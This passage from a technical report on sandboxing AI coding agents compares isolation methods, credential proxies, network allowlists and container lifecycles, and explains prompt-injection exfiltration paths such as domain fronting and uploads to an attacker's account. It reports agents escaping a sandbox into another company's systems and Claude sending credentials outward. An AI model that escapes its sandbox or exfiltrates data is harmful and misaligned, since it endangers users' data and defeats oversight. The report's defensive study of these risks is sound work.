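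If a command exploits a bug in the microVM's kernel, the attacker controls the microVM but not the host. The next barrier is the virtual machine monitor. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) describes it as a host program that sets up the virtual machine, manages its memory and handles its network traffic. The host's security therefore depends on the monitor, the host kernel's support for virtualisation and the processor. gVisor's developers, who have an interest in the comparison, argue that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a sandbox safer, because the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complex than a simple system call and many monitors run without a sandbox around them. Firecracker reduces both risks by imitating few devices and confining its monitor.

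Firecracker runs a real Linux kernel in each microVM, so most Linux software runs unchanged. Its compatibility limits concern the host, which must support hardware virtualisation. Many rented virtual servers do not, but gVisor's default mode works without it. Each microVM also needs a kernel file and a file-system image, as in AWS's introductory example, so the retailer would have one more kernel to keep up to date.

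### Sandboxes without a second kernel: Sandlock and WebAssembly

Like a container, Sandlock shares the host's kernel, but it doesn't need images, cgroups or root access. It confines individual commands on a developer's own machine, where the agent runs alongside the developer's editor and login keys. The kernel enforces the fixed rules through a seccomp filter and Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to directories and network ports. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does. If the command tries to connect to a server, the kernel holds the call while the supervisor checks the address against a list. The supervisor then makes the connection itself using its own copy of the address, so the command cannot substitute a different one after the check.

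The harness can tighten the rules while a command is running. Installing packages needs network access, but the tests that follow may not, so the harness can withdraw it when the test program starts. Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions. In the billing task, one stage could read the customer records without network access and pass a list of faulty postcodes to a second stage that can look them up online. Sandlock enforces each stage's permissions but does not inspect the data that passes between them, so a hijacked first stage could send whole records to the second.

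Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, the supervisor and the harness, and exclude kernel bugs from their security claims. They ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted server, and all ten gave the results the rules required. The checks show that the rules take effect, but none was an attempt to break the sandbox itself. The resource limits are weaker than those of cgroups, because the supervisor counts only the memory that programs request through certain system calls and misses growth by other routes. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code, but recommend cgroups against code written to exhaust the kernel's memory. For hostile code from many customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM.

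Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later. Python, Node, make and pytest worked unmodified once Wang and Zheng gave them access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wide range of tools.

WebAssembly confines a program through the format of its code. The developer compiles the program into portable instructions, and a separate program called the runtime executes them. These instructions include no system calls, so the program can reach files and the network only through functions that the runtime supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of such functions. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses WASI to examine untrusted MCP tools. Its scanner gives a tool selected environment variables and a single data directory, and denies or controls network access by default.

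The trusted components are the runtime, the functions it supplies and the host kernel beneath it. Environments with more features have more trusted components. For example, agentOS, a product sold by the company Rivet, runs WebAssembly, JavaScript and Python for agents and has its own file system, process table and permission rules. Rivet's *Security Model* treats the code that implements all of these as trusted, along with the application that chooses the mounts and credentials. The product is in beta and still undergoing security review.

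WebAssembly's compatibility limits are the most severe of the four. Of Tan and colleagues' 30 test programs, 12 ran directly as WebAssembly, 3 needed an adapter and 15 ran only as ordinary processes. None of the eight Python programs ran directly. When the researchers scanned 100 popular MCP repositories, they ran mostly unmodified servers as ordinary processes, and they advise putting such servers in Docker or a similar sandbox. The retailer could perhaps compile a small postcode checker to WebAssembly, but the billing agent's shell needs compilers and test tools that expect a complete operating system.

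### Start-up time, speed and memory

Published start-up times often measure different things. Wang and Zheng took the median time of 20 runs of a command that prints one line, on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They measured only Sandlock, Docker and the bare machine, and list times for other sandboxes without saying how they were obtained. Firecracker's figure comes from its specification, as quoted in the blog post *Firecracker* (2021), whose author also used Firecracker to start complete Ubuntu systems.

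| Sandbox | Start-up time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | Measured by Wang and Zheng |
| Docker | about 260 ms | Same test, calculated from their figure of 44 times Sandlock's time |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | Listed by Wang and Zheng without test conditions |
| Firecracker, minimal guest | at most 125 ms | Specification, from the start command to the guest's first program |
| Firecracker, full Ubuntu guest | roughly 2–3 seconds | One developer's experience |

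The 125-millisecond figure is for a microVM with two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. A full Ubuntu system takes much longer because it starts many services after that point. It was still far quicker than the blogger's earlier attempts with QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine program, which took 20 seconds or more, and a rented cloud server, which took about a minute. For WebAssembly, the scans by Tan and colleagues took a median of 3.2 seconds, but this includes building and starting ordinary MCP servers, so it does not show how long WebAssembly itself takes to start.

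Start-up time matters most if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. At 30 commands a minute, Docker's 260 milliseconds would add up to about eight seconds of waiting per minute, and Sandlock's 6 milliseconds would add up to about a fifth of a second. If the harness runs every command in one Docker container, the delay occurs only once, which is negligible in a task of several days.

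Wang and Zheng also tested running speed with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 on the bare machine, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the bare machine's speed. But this test used Sandlock's fixed rules, which the kernel applies without involving the supervisor. When the supervisor had to check each message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds in Sandlock, compared with 20 on the bare machine and 19 in Docker. A rule that allows only named servers requires this check. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a call to a language model, but they would noticeably slow a program that sends thousands of small database queries.

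Memory figures are harder to compare. Firecracker's specification limits the monitor's overhead to 5 MiB for the small microVM described above, but the guest's kernel and programs also need memory. AWS gives a default of 128 MiB for each microVM, which a large test suite would soon exceed. A container doesn't need memory for a separate kernel. According to gVisor, its sandbox can take and release memory as needed, while a virtual machine has to reserve it in advance. A guest kernel may also keep copies of file data that the host already holds. Wang and Zheng did not measure Sandlock's memory use, but it adds only a supervisor process and no second kernel.

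### SideKernel and the price of convenience

For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox and 35 had never done so. Most of those 35 had never considered it. Current and former sandbox users complained mainly about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts and university forums, and a third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general is probably lower.

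Prasakis built SideKernel to remove these obstacles on Macs. It runs Claude Code in a microVM, mounts the current directory automatically and lets the user paste text and images between the Mac and the microVM. Prasakis compared it with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests. Each test checked whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do a particular thing.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup and saved state (9) | Total (23) |
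|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

These totals measure features, and Prasakis acknowledges the bias in evaluating a product he developed. He also seems to have applied one test loosely. The test requires the user to bring in an outside file without typing a command on the host, but Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM passed using such a command. Under the written rule, each would lose a point and SideKernel would lead alone, but the gap between the top two and the rest would remain.

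Some of SideKernel's conveniences weaken its isolation, and Prasakis lists two as accepted risks. The automatic mount lets the agent read, change or destroy everything in the current directory. SideKernel also makes any network port that opens inside the microVM available on the Mac, so a malicious agent can present a hostile service there without the user's involvement. In Docker Sandboxes, the user must run a command for each port and so decides which ones to expose, but both approaches receive the same point in the test.

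SideKernel's network control is coarse as well. It either allows all internet access or blocks everything except Anthropic's service, so a user whose agent needs to download a package must allow all access. The stricter setting still permits the service through which the attacker in the Cowork case received the stolen files. The other four sandboxes let the user permit selected addresses. Prasakis bases SideKernel's security on its microVM design, and the implementation has had no formal review.

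### The claim a well-configured container supports

The security claim for an ordinary container has to exclude attackers with a working exploit for the shared kernel. This is a substantial exclusion because a capable agent may find unpatched flaws. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found and combined several vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim also doesn't cover misuse of the files, credentials and tools that the developer deliberately gives the agent.

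Within those limits, the retailer could make the following claim about the billing agent's container:

1. The adversary controls every program in the container, including the agent's shell, but has no working exploit for the host's kernel, the container engine or the processor.
2. This adversary cannot read or change host files outside the mounts, control processes outside the container, or exceed the container's limits on memory, processor time and number of processes.
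3. The host runs a patched kernel. The container is unprivileged, has no access to the engine's control socket, and maps root to an ordinary account. It has only the capabilities that its tools need, Docker's default system-call filter or a stricter one, cgroup limits, and one writable mount, which contains the repository.
4. The claim holds from the container's start until it stops, someone changes one of these settings, or a relevant flaw becomes known that the host has not yet patched.

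If the retailer moved the same shell into a microVM, the host's files would still be out of reach even if the adversary in the first part also had an exploit for the guest's kernel.

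## Files, credentials and network access that pass through the bridge

The billing agent needs its files, credentials and tools to do its job, so anyone who can steer the agent can use them without breaking out of a container.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that acts for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler could also write to its own system directory, where it kept statistics on language use. The company's billing file was in the same directory, so the compiler could write to it but ordinary users could not. In UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file as the debugging file.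 The operating system checks that the compiler may write to the file and lets it overwrite the billing data.

An agent can end up in the compiler's position. Suppose the developer lets the agent email customers through the mail tool to ask about unclear addresses. An outsider posing as a customer emails instructions to include the repository's source code in the reply. If the model follows them, the agent reads the code from its mount and calls the mail tool, the gateway adds the mail password, and the mail server delivers the message. A microVM with its own kernel would not change the outcome, because the developer granted every permission involved and no process leaves its container.

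Tymshare could have made the compiler check whether the user was allowed to write to the named file. A harness cannot easily make the same check, because the model's context contains both the developer's request and the outsider's message, and the tool call does not record which of them led to it.

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, use the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together allow this kind of theft: the agent can read private data, it reads text from untrusted people, and it can send data out. If any one condition is removed, the attack fails. The billing agent has to read customers' mail and the code, so the retailer would have to restrict what the agent can send. Errico and colleagues, who work at companies that sell security and MCP products, add that network isolation helps little when an agent can use several MCP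 servers, because the agent carries data from one to another.

NanoClaw, a program that connects agents to chat services, is designed on the assumption that prompt injection will eventually succeed. According to its documentation, a compromised agent can still message anyone it normally writes to, read or destroy everything in its workspace, make requests with its credentials, and save instructions that affect its later sessions. NanoClaw's remedy is to separate agents by the people they deal with, so that an agent that talks to strangers has no access to a code repository. The retailer could give the customer mail to a second agent that passes only corrected addresses to the first, in a fixed format.

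### What a mount allows

Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely warns that even a read-only mount of a code directory can expose credentials, for example in a settings file next to the source code. It suggests copying only the files the agent needs.

The guide describes several options for an agent that has to write files. A temporary file system in memory disappears when the container stops. An overlay stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so the developer can inspect them before applying or discarding them. The guide recommends a dedicated volume away from sensitive directories for output that must last. An overlay would suit the billing repository, because the developer has to review the code changes anyway.

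A mount allowlist limits which host directories anyone can attach to a container. When someone requests an extra mount, NanoClaw applies these rules in order:

1. The path inside the container must be relative and cannot lead out of the directory reserved for extra mounts.
2. NanoClaw follows any symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path, to find the real host directory.
3. That directory must not match a list of blocked names, such as those for login keys and cloud credentials. The operator can add to the built-in list but cannot shorten it.
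4. The directory must be inside one that the operator has approved.
5. The mount is read-only unless both the request and the approved directory's entry allow writing.

Without the second rule, a harmless-looking link could lead to a blocked directory. The allowlist is kept outside the project's files, where no agent can edit it. If it is missing, NanoClaw refuses all extra mounts.

A writable mount also lets the agent influence programs that run outside the container. If the agent changes a build script in the repository and the developer later runs it on a laptop, the script runs with the developer's rights. The same applies to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at steps such as a commit. The developer can review such files before using them, or run the changed code in a container too. Another defence is to mount sensitive files read-only on top of the writable directory.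 NanoClaw does this with the agent's configuration file, so the agent cannot grant itself more access. NanoClaw also refuses to mount a directory of helper programs that the operator runs on the host.

Even a host program that only delivers files can become a confused deputy. NanoClaw's host process puts chat attachments in an agent-writable inbox folder. A compromised agent could replace the folder with a symbolic link, and the host process would write the attachment somewhere the agent cannot reach. NanoClaw therefore checks that the inbox is a real folder, resolves the final path, and refuses to write outside the session's directory or through an existing file.

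### File tools and servers outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If the sandbox hides the developer's login keys, a shell command cannot print them, but the built-in read tool can still open the file containing them unless another rule forbids it. The University of Vermont warns in its guide to Claude Code that a control on one of these paths does not automatically cover the other.

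Claude Code controls its file tools with permission rules, which the harness checks before a tool runs. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, combines these rules with the sandbox in *Secure agent setup*, its guide to running Claude Code. The project trusts them less for shell commands, because they match a command's text and differently worded commands can run the same program. It therefore relies on the sandbox's network rules to stop data from leaving. Magpie makes an exception for GitHub's command-line tool, which runs outside the sandbox so that it can read its login token, and the sandbox's file and network limits therefore do not apply to it.

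MCP servers that a user has installed for all projects are included in every session, along with their access tokens. If the retailer's developer added a personal file server months ago, the billing agent could call it. Magpie recommends checking the list every three months and removing unused servers. Anthropic's solution is to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, which puts file tools, local MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary as the shell. But the harness then shares a container with the commands it is supposed to control, which OpenAI warns against.

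### Hiding a credential and limiting its use

The simplest way to give an agent a password is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Programs that the agent launches normally inherit it, so an injected command can read it. Keys can also get into the environment by accident. Apache Magpie notes that an agent started from a developer's terminal inherits any keys that the terminal's settings load. Its setup launches the agent through a small program that first removes variables that look like credentials.

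A credential proxy keeps the secret outside the container. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. The proxy can also log requests and refuse those to destinations that are not on a list. NanoClaw's proxy is part of a credential vault on the host. If a tool requires a credential file, NanoClaw supplies one with a placeholder instead of the secret. If NanoClaw cannot reach the vault, it does not start the container.

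A proxy cannot add a key to an encrypted request, because it cannot read the request. Anthropic's guide describes two solutions. The agent can call a tool whose server runs outside the container and makes the authenticated request, as the retailer's mail server does. Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic, add the key and encrypt it again. This works for any web service and needs no special tool, but programs in the container must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real service's.

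A proxy hides a secret key from the agent but does not prevent the agent from using it. If an injected instruction leads the agent to make a request, the proxy adds the key as it would for any other request. However, the attacker cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere or after the task ends. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude would have had no credentials to send if only a proxy had held them.

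The retailer has to restrict the account behind the key to limit what an attacker can do through the proxy. A database account that can change only address fields cannot delete orders, no matter who wrote the instruction. NanoClaw can also require an administrator to approve each use of a secret. It holds the request and shows the administrator the destination and a preview of the contents. Manual approval suits rare actions, such as releasing new software, but few people would read thousands of address updates carefully.

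### Network access

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a compromised agent could send out files such as login keys if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

The strictest setting gives the container no network, so it cannot look up or contact any other machine. According to Anthropic's guide, the developer can then add one route out by running a proxy on the host and mounting the proxy's socket in the container. Everything the agent sends to another machine must go through this proxy, which can apply an allowlist of hostnames. For the billing agent's shell, the allowlist might need only the site it downloads packages from.

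The guide states two limits of such a list. First, the agent can send data to any host on it. A hostname identifies a service but not an account, so a rule that allows GitHub allows an attacker's repositories as well as the retailer's. The Cowork thief exploited this by having Claude upload files to a different account on a permitted service. Second, an ordinary proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies and does not decrypt the connection. On a large network that serves many sites, a client may be able to name an allowed site while its encrypted request goes to another, a technique called domain fronting.

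An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic, so it can check the request's real destination and contents. It could allow downloads and refuse uploads, or replace any key in a request with the company's own. In the Cowork case, replacing the key would have sent the files to the user's account. The disadvantages are that the proxy requires extra certificates and can read everything the agent sends. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, as the built-in web client in Node.js does by default. A firewall then has to redirect their traffic to the proxy or block it.

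By default, NanoClaw's containers have normal internet access, and their traffic goes through the vault only if a program follows the proxy settings. A compromised agent could therefore connect directly and avoid the vault's approvals and logs. A lockdown setting puts the containers on an internal network where they can reach only the vault's gateway, but it is off by default because it breaks tools that need a direct connection. The documentation's claim that a compromised agent has "nowhere to go" can be true only when the lockdown is on.

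Even perfect network rules for the shell's container would not stop the theft by mail, because the code leaves through the mail server, which must be able to reach the company's mail system. The limit has to be in the mail tool or the gateway, for example a rule that messages to customers may contain only a standard question about their address and no attachments.

### AgentBound: permissions for each tool server

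In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give each MCP server a list of permissions, much as Android does for apps. Without such a list, a server has all the rights of the account that launched it. To define these permissions, they matched 16 uses of agents, collected from 11 papers, to Android permissions. They then removed the phone-specific permissions, merged some narrow ones and added desktop permissions, such as reading environment variables.

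Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the general permissions it needs. For the mail server, these would be outgoing network access and reading environment variables. When the server starts, the user approves specific directories, hosts and variables. AgentBound stops the launch if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list.

Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write them for 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in PulseMCP, an online directory. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and produced five drafts, which GPT-5 merged after checking the code again. According to the manifests, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% needed environment variables and 74% needed to read files.

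To check the results, the researchers posted 96 manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the developers for corrections. About a quarter replied. The paper reports 80.9% accuracy, which appears to be the share of manifests that developers accepted, 17 of the 21 they decided on. No developer reported a missing permission.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 24 servers each. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions (96.4%). This figure makes the generated manifests look better than they are, because many of the decisions are easy, such as whether a database server needs a microphone. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the models had left out a permission, so the developers may have overlooked omissions. A missing permission usually makes a server fail until someone adds it. The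 other six were unnecessary permissions, which are worse for security because the server still works and so nobody notices them.

AgentBound enforces the manifest by running the server in a Docker container. It mounts the approved directories, passes in the approved variables and sets firewall rules for the approved hosts. It does not yet have detailed controls for devices such as cameras. The container installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect. Packages can run code during installation, so a malicious one could read the mounted files and send them out. Installing the package beforehand, in a container without mounts or secrets, would prevent this.

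The delay is small. Excluding installation, starting a server took about 90 to 320 milliseconds longer on a Mac than running it directly, and about 180 to 430 longer on Debian Linux. Once the server was running, operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 on Debian.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and report that it blocked nine attacks. In one, a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address, and the firewall blocked the connection. The nine seem to include a server that combines several attacks, only some of which AgentBound stops. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests, and a tester approved the detailed permissions, so the tests don't show what happens if a hurried user approves access to a whole home directory.

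The other five attacks succeeded because they stayed within the servers' permissions or did not involve system resources:

- A time server's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments that it made with another server's tool.
- A WeChat server let an attacker insert commands into database queries that it had permission to make.
- Two servers injected instructions that affected only the model.
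- One server had a flaw in its own logic that did not involve files, commands or the network.

AgentBound would not stop the theft by mail either, because the manifest and the user's approval can restrict the mail server to the company's mail system but not restrict who receives a message.

### Admitting servers and individual tools

AgentBound limits a server that someone has already chosen. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a way for a gateway to control which servers an agent may use and which of their tools it may call. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software.

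In Enclawed, a server publishes a signed document at a fixed web address, giving its identity, its publisher and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before the agent can call any tool, the gateway checks that the signer's key is one it trusts, that the key has not expired and that the signature is valid. It also checks that the signer is authorized to approve the stated level and that this level is high enough for the data. If the document names particular hosts, the server must be at one of them. The trusted keys are part of the gateway's configuration, which it locks at startup. The strict edition refuses a server that fails a check, while the open edition issues a warning and lets the operator decide. Both record the result in a tamper-evident log.

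The gateway keeps an allowlist of tools for each approved server and rejects calls to any other tool before they reach the network, even if the server advertises that tool. In Metere's example, the agent can search Gmail and create drafts but cannot call a tool that deletes everything. Google's server publishes no signed document, so Enclawed supplies its own signed file for it, and the protection comes from the tool allowlist. The theft by mail would fail if the retailer allowed the agent only to create drafts and a person read them before sending.

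Metere used a small language model to generate 27,025 tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the gateway rejected all of them. This is weak evidence because the gateway accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key, so every attempt was bound to fail if the code worked as intended. A smaller set of tests was more useful. It showed that an earlier version accepted a valid document from the wrong server, which Metere fixed by adding the host check.

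Metere excludes the content of messages, changes to a tool after approval, and harm that an approved server does through its permitted tools. The last of these can be serious. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the mail service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a copy of every message. A mail agent's tool allowlist might well include the server's sending tool, and the copies could leave through the mail service that the server needs to reach. The signature check would have helped only if no trusted signer had approved the server.

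### Tracing what a tool returns to the model

A tool server often has access to secrets that the agent doesn't, and its replies can bring those secrets into the model's context. MCP-SandboxScan, by Tan and colleagues, describes SandScope, a scanner that looks for such leaks. The paper focuses mainly on confused deputies, which are non-malicious tools that return private data because an attacker influenced the request.

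SandScope puts a different marker in an environment variable, in a file and in the tool's input. It then calls the tool and searches the parts of the reply that a harness would show to the model. Any marker found there identifies the source of the data. SandScope also recognises partial copies of the markers and a few common encodings. It gave the expected result for 28 of the 30 test programs and raised no false alarms. The two it missed were built to contact an attacker's server and left no sign of this in their output.

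Tan and colleagues got 35 of the 100 popular MCP repositories to run well enough for a basic scan. They made further calls to 33 of these and found markers in replies from 12. One server returned the contents of an environment variable. A real key in that variable would have reached the model, even if the developer had set up a credential proxy for the agent's own requests. Another server only repeated the agent's input in an error message, which is usually harmless, so the 12 servers are not necessarily vulnerable.

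A tool may be unsafe even if SandScope finds no marker. SandScope cannot recognise data that a tool has encrypted or summarised. It also avoids tools that write or delete, and its invented inputs may never reach the code that handles a secret. Four of the 33 servers showed network activity that their tool descriptions had not suggested, so a developer who writes network rules from descriptions alone may overlook some of that activity.

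The retailer could use the same method on its database tool. A tester would put one marker in the tool's password and another in the order history of an invented customer, use the tool to update that customer's address, and search its reply for both markers. If the order-history marker appeared, the tool would be giving the agent more data than an address change requires.

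## Starting, stopping and replacing containers

Over five days, the retailer may start, stop and replace the billing agent's container many times. Each change can interrupt the agent's work or leave something behind, such as a valid password or a rented test database that nobody uses any more.

### The states of an agent's container

An agent's container typically passes through seven states, some of them many times in one task, though platforms name these states differently.

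| State | What brings it about | What the bridge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The platform makes a container from an image | Supply mounts, network rules and access to credentials, and hold back calls |
| Ready | The programs in the container answer a test request | Connect the tools and pass their list to the harness |
| Busy | The harness sends a tool call | Carry the call, apply its time limit and return the result |
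| Idle | The last call ends | Start an inactivity timer |
| Paused | The timer runs out or an operator suspends the container | Withdraw credentials and discard the container's old address |
| Draining | The platform announces a shutdown | Refuse new calls and let running ones finish |
| Removed | The platform deletes the container | Revoke credentials, release paid resources and delete unneeded volumes |

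A container may exist for some time before it can do any work. Many errors in OpenHands' original version arose because the harness called a sandbox too early. Agent Sandbox is an open-source extension of Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on a group of machines and starts them in units called pods. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, setting a sandbox to "Running" only requests a pod, and a separate status shows when it is ready. Operators can shorten the wait with a pool of pods that are already running. A request that adds its own environment variables or volumes can't use this pool, so a new sandbox starts more slowly if it is given a password as a variable.

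The end of a tool call can be hard to detect. The agent in Agent Sandbox's *Sandboxed Tools Example (Go)* cancels a call after two minutes by default. This closes the connection, but a background process that the command started may keep running in a container that now looks idle.

An idle agent may also have more work to do. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long tasks, a session is "idle" both when the agent has finished and when it is waiting for a person (Anthropic, *Session operations*). If the retailer deleted every idle session, it could delete the billing agent's session while the accounts department was still writing its answer.

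Pausing can also mean different things. Agent Sandbox suspends a sandbox by ending its pod and keeping its volumes. When the operator resumes it, Kubernetes creates a new pod and attaches the old volumes. The billing agent's files on those volumes would survive, but its test server would not be running, and the bridge would have to look up the new pod's address. The new pod also uses the current settings, so if someone changed them during the pause, a security claim about the old configuration may no longer apply.

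### Reuse and expiry in Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

The example agent runs its loop in a harness outside the sandbox and creates a pod at the first tool call. Later calls in the same session reuse the pod, which reduces the overhead from several seconds to milliseconds. The harness sets the sandbox to expire in five minutes and resets the timer at each new call. Kubernetes runs the timer, so it deletes the sandbox when calls stop, even if the harness has crashed or the user has left.

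Only new calls reset the timer, so a developer who raised the two-minute call limit to an hour for a slow test suite would also have to lengthen the timer. Otherwise, Kubernetes could delete the sandbox while the tests were running.

The billing agent would lose such a sandbox whenever it waited more than five minutes for a reply by mail. The example agent prepares for this by copying the sandbox's home directory to the user's machine after each round of tool calls. When the session resumes, the agent unpacks the latest copy into a new sandbox.

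Keeping every agent's pod running would avoid the interruption but waste resources. CNCF's *Graphic* (2026) describes how the open-source project kagent first ran many agents in one shared program, then gave each agent its own pod. The separate pods isolated the agents and gave each an identity, but an agent may work for only a few seconds or minutes and then sit idle. In kagent's newer design, a fixed number of pods serve as workers. The system places an agent on a free worker when a task arrives and removes it afterwards, so the cluster can support many more agents than pods.

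A sandbox without a shutdown time runs until someone deletes it. Operators can also set a timer that starts when the container finishes its work, but by default Kubernetes restarts any container that exits, so the container never counts as finished and the timer never starts. Agent Sandbox calls the results "zombie sandboxes". It recommends turning off restarts for one-off jobs. For coding agents, it recommends both restarting only after a failure and setting a fixed shutdown time.

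Data can remain after expiry. By default, Agent Sandbox deletes the expired pod but keeps the sandbox's record and volumes. If the billing agent had copied customer records to a volume, they would remain there until someone deleted the sandbox itself.

### Disposable containers and unfinished work

Container platforms let operators stop or replace a container at any time. Restarting a container clears its programs' memory but keeps its files. Replacing it, for example after an update, also deletes the files, so only data in volumes or external systems survives.

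Agent frameworks, by contrast, assume that work can be paused and resumed. LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, can save conversations between requests, pause a run indefinitely until a person approves the next step, and resume interrupted work. Container and framework documentation each cover only their own system's behaviour, so a developer can follow both sets of instructions and still lose work.

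Docker's stop command first sends the container's main process a SIGTERM signal to request a shutdown. If the process is still running after a grace period (10 seconds by default on Linux), Docker sends SIGKILL, which ends it before it can run any cleanup code. After SIGTERM, LangGraph's production server accepts no new runs and, by default, gives current ones 180 seconds to finish.

Suppose the billing agent ran on this server and needed another 40 seconds to convert a batch of addresses when the retailer installed an update:

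1. Docker sends SIGTERM. The server refuses new runs and continues with the batch.
2. Ten seconds later, Docker sends SIGKILL. The server stops with 30 seconds of work left and 170 seconds of its own waiting time unused.
3. A new server finds the unfinished run and resumes it from the last saved step. It repeats the interrupted step from the beginning, including any address changes or messages that step had already made or sent.

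If the server had reached its own limit, it would have cancelled the run and put it back in the queue. SIGKILL prevents this, so another part of the system has to find the interrupted run. LangChain's hosted service looks for such runs about every two minutes, according to *Deployment silently crashes*, a thread on the company's forum.

The retailer could fix the mismatch by raising Docker's grace period to more than 180 seconds. The stop signal must also reach the server. Docker sends it only to the main process, so if that process is a shell script that doesn't pass the signal on, the server never starts to shut down.

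Matching the two periods doesn't help runs that take longer than both. In July 2026, a LangChain customer whose runs could last 20 minutes asked for help in the forum thread *Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*. Server shutdowns had interrupted seven runs during two and a half hours of heavy testing. Two of them were interrupted repeatedly and failed after three attempts. The replies suggested a longer limit, which can be up to an hour, and smaller steps, so that a resumed run has less to repeat. The customer suspected that the service was removing servers as demand fell. A later reply pointed out that the service waits 30 minutes before removing them, and that updates or machine replacements could also interrupt runs.

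### The fourteen obligations

*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) uses only official documentation to set out what a deployment must do to reconcile LangGraph with Docker, Docker Compose (a tool for running several containers together) and Kubernetes. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for pairs of statements in which a routine platform event could violate a LangGraph requirement, and a script checked that each quotation was exact.

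This produced 45 candidate obligations. Two of the researchers independently judged each one and agreed on 41. They rejected 11 candidates, for example because a conflict would arise only under unusual settings, and merged the remaining 34 into 14.

To see how often developers meet these obligations, the researchers searched GitHub for LangGraph projects with at least ten stars and a container deployment. They found 574, then removed those that didn't run their own agent in a container or that combined several unrelated agents. This left 433 systems, and at least one obligation applied to 327 of them.

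| Obligation | Systems it applies to | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives a container replacement | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| All copies of a system reach the same state | 19 | 3 |
| The database is available before setup begins | 46 | 6 of 42 assessed |
| The grace period is long enough for running work | 27 | 8 of 8 assessed |
| The shutdown signal reaches the application | 15 | 3 |
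| The system saves progress during a run | 9 | 1 |
| Repeating an interrupted action does no harm | 87 | Not assessable from files |
| Interrupted runs resume | 61 | Not assessable from files |
| The server restarts after a crash | 11 | 6 of 7 assessed |
| An update leaves a server running | 12 | 7 of 8 assessed |
| The memory limit allows for all simultaneous runs | 53 | Not assessable from files |
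| The release of external resources doesn't depend on shutdown code alone | 22 | 14 |
| Users can resume an interrupted stream of output | 155 | Not assessable from files |

Of the 99 systems that lose state on a restart, 77 have no permanent storage. The other 22 have a database or similar store but don't save the agent's state there. Eleven more systems keep their state through a restart but lose it when someone replaces the container. Of the 56 systems assessed that wait for human approval, 23 would lose the waiting run on a restart.

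Saving state doesn't ensure that work continues after an interruption. Of the 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 have no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run, though 28 of those 54 save their state. After a restart, one of these 28 systems may show a complete record of the work done before the interruption, but it won't finish the job.

Mastouri and colleagues describe their violation rates as lower bounds, because they counted a violation only when the files showed one. But they may have counted systems whose developers accepted losing state. For example, a demonstration chatbot that remembers earlier messages counts as needing durable state under the study's definition, even if its developer never intended conversations to survive a restart. The figures cover only public Python projects that use one framework, so they don't show how often private commercial systems or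 agents built with other frameworks fail.

### Induced failures and developers' repairs

The researchers then ran 12 of the systems and caused seven kinds of event, including restarts, replacements, crashes and stops with Docker's default grace period. All 12 used the same model through a proxy that recorded every request. To test whether a conversation survived, they asked about it after the event and checked whether the request to the model included the earlier messages. To interrupt a run in progress, they had the proxy hold a model request for up to a minute while they caused the event.

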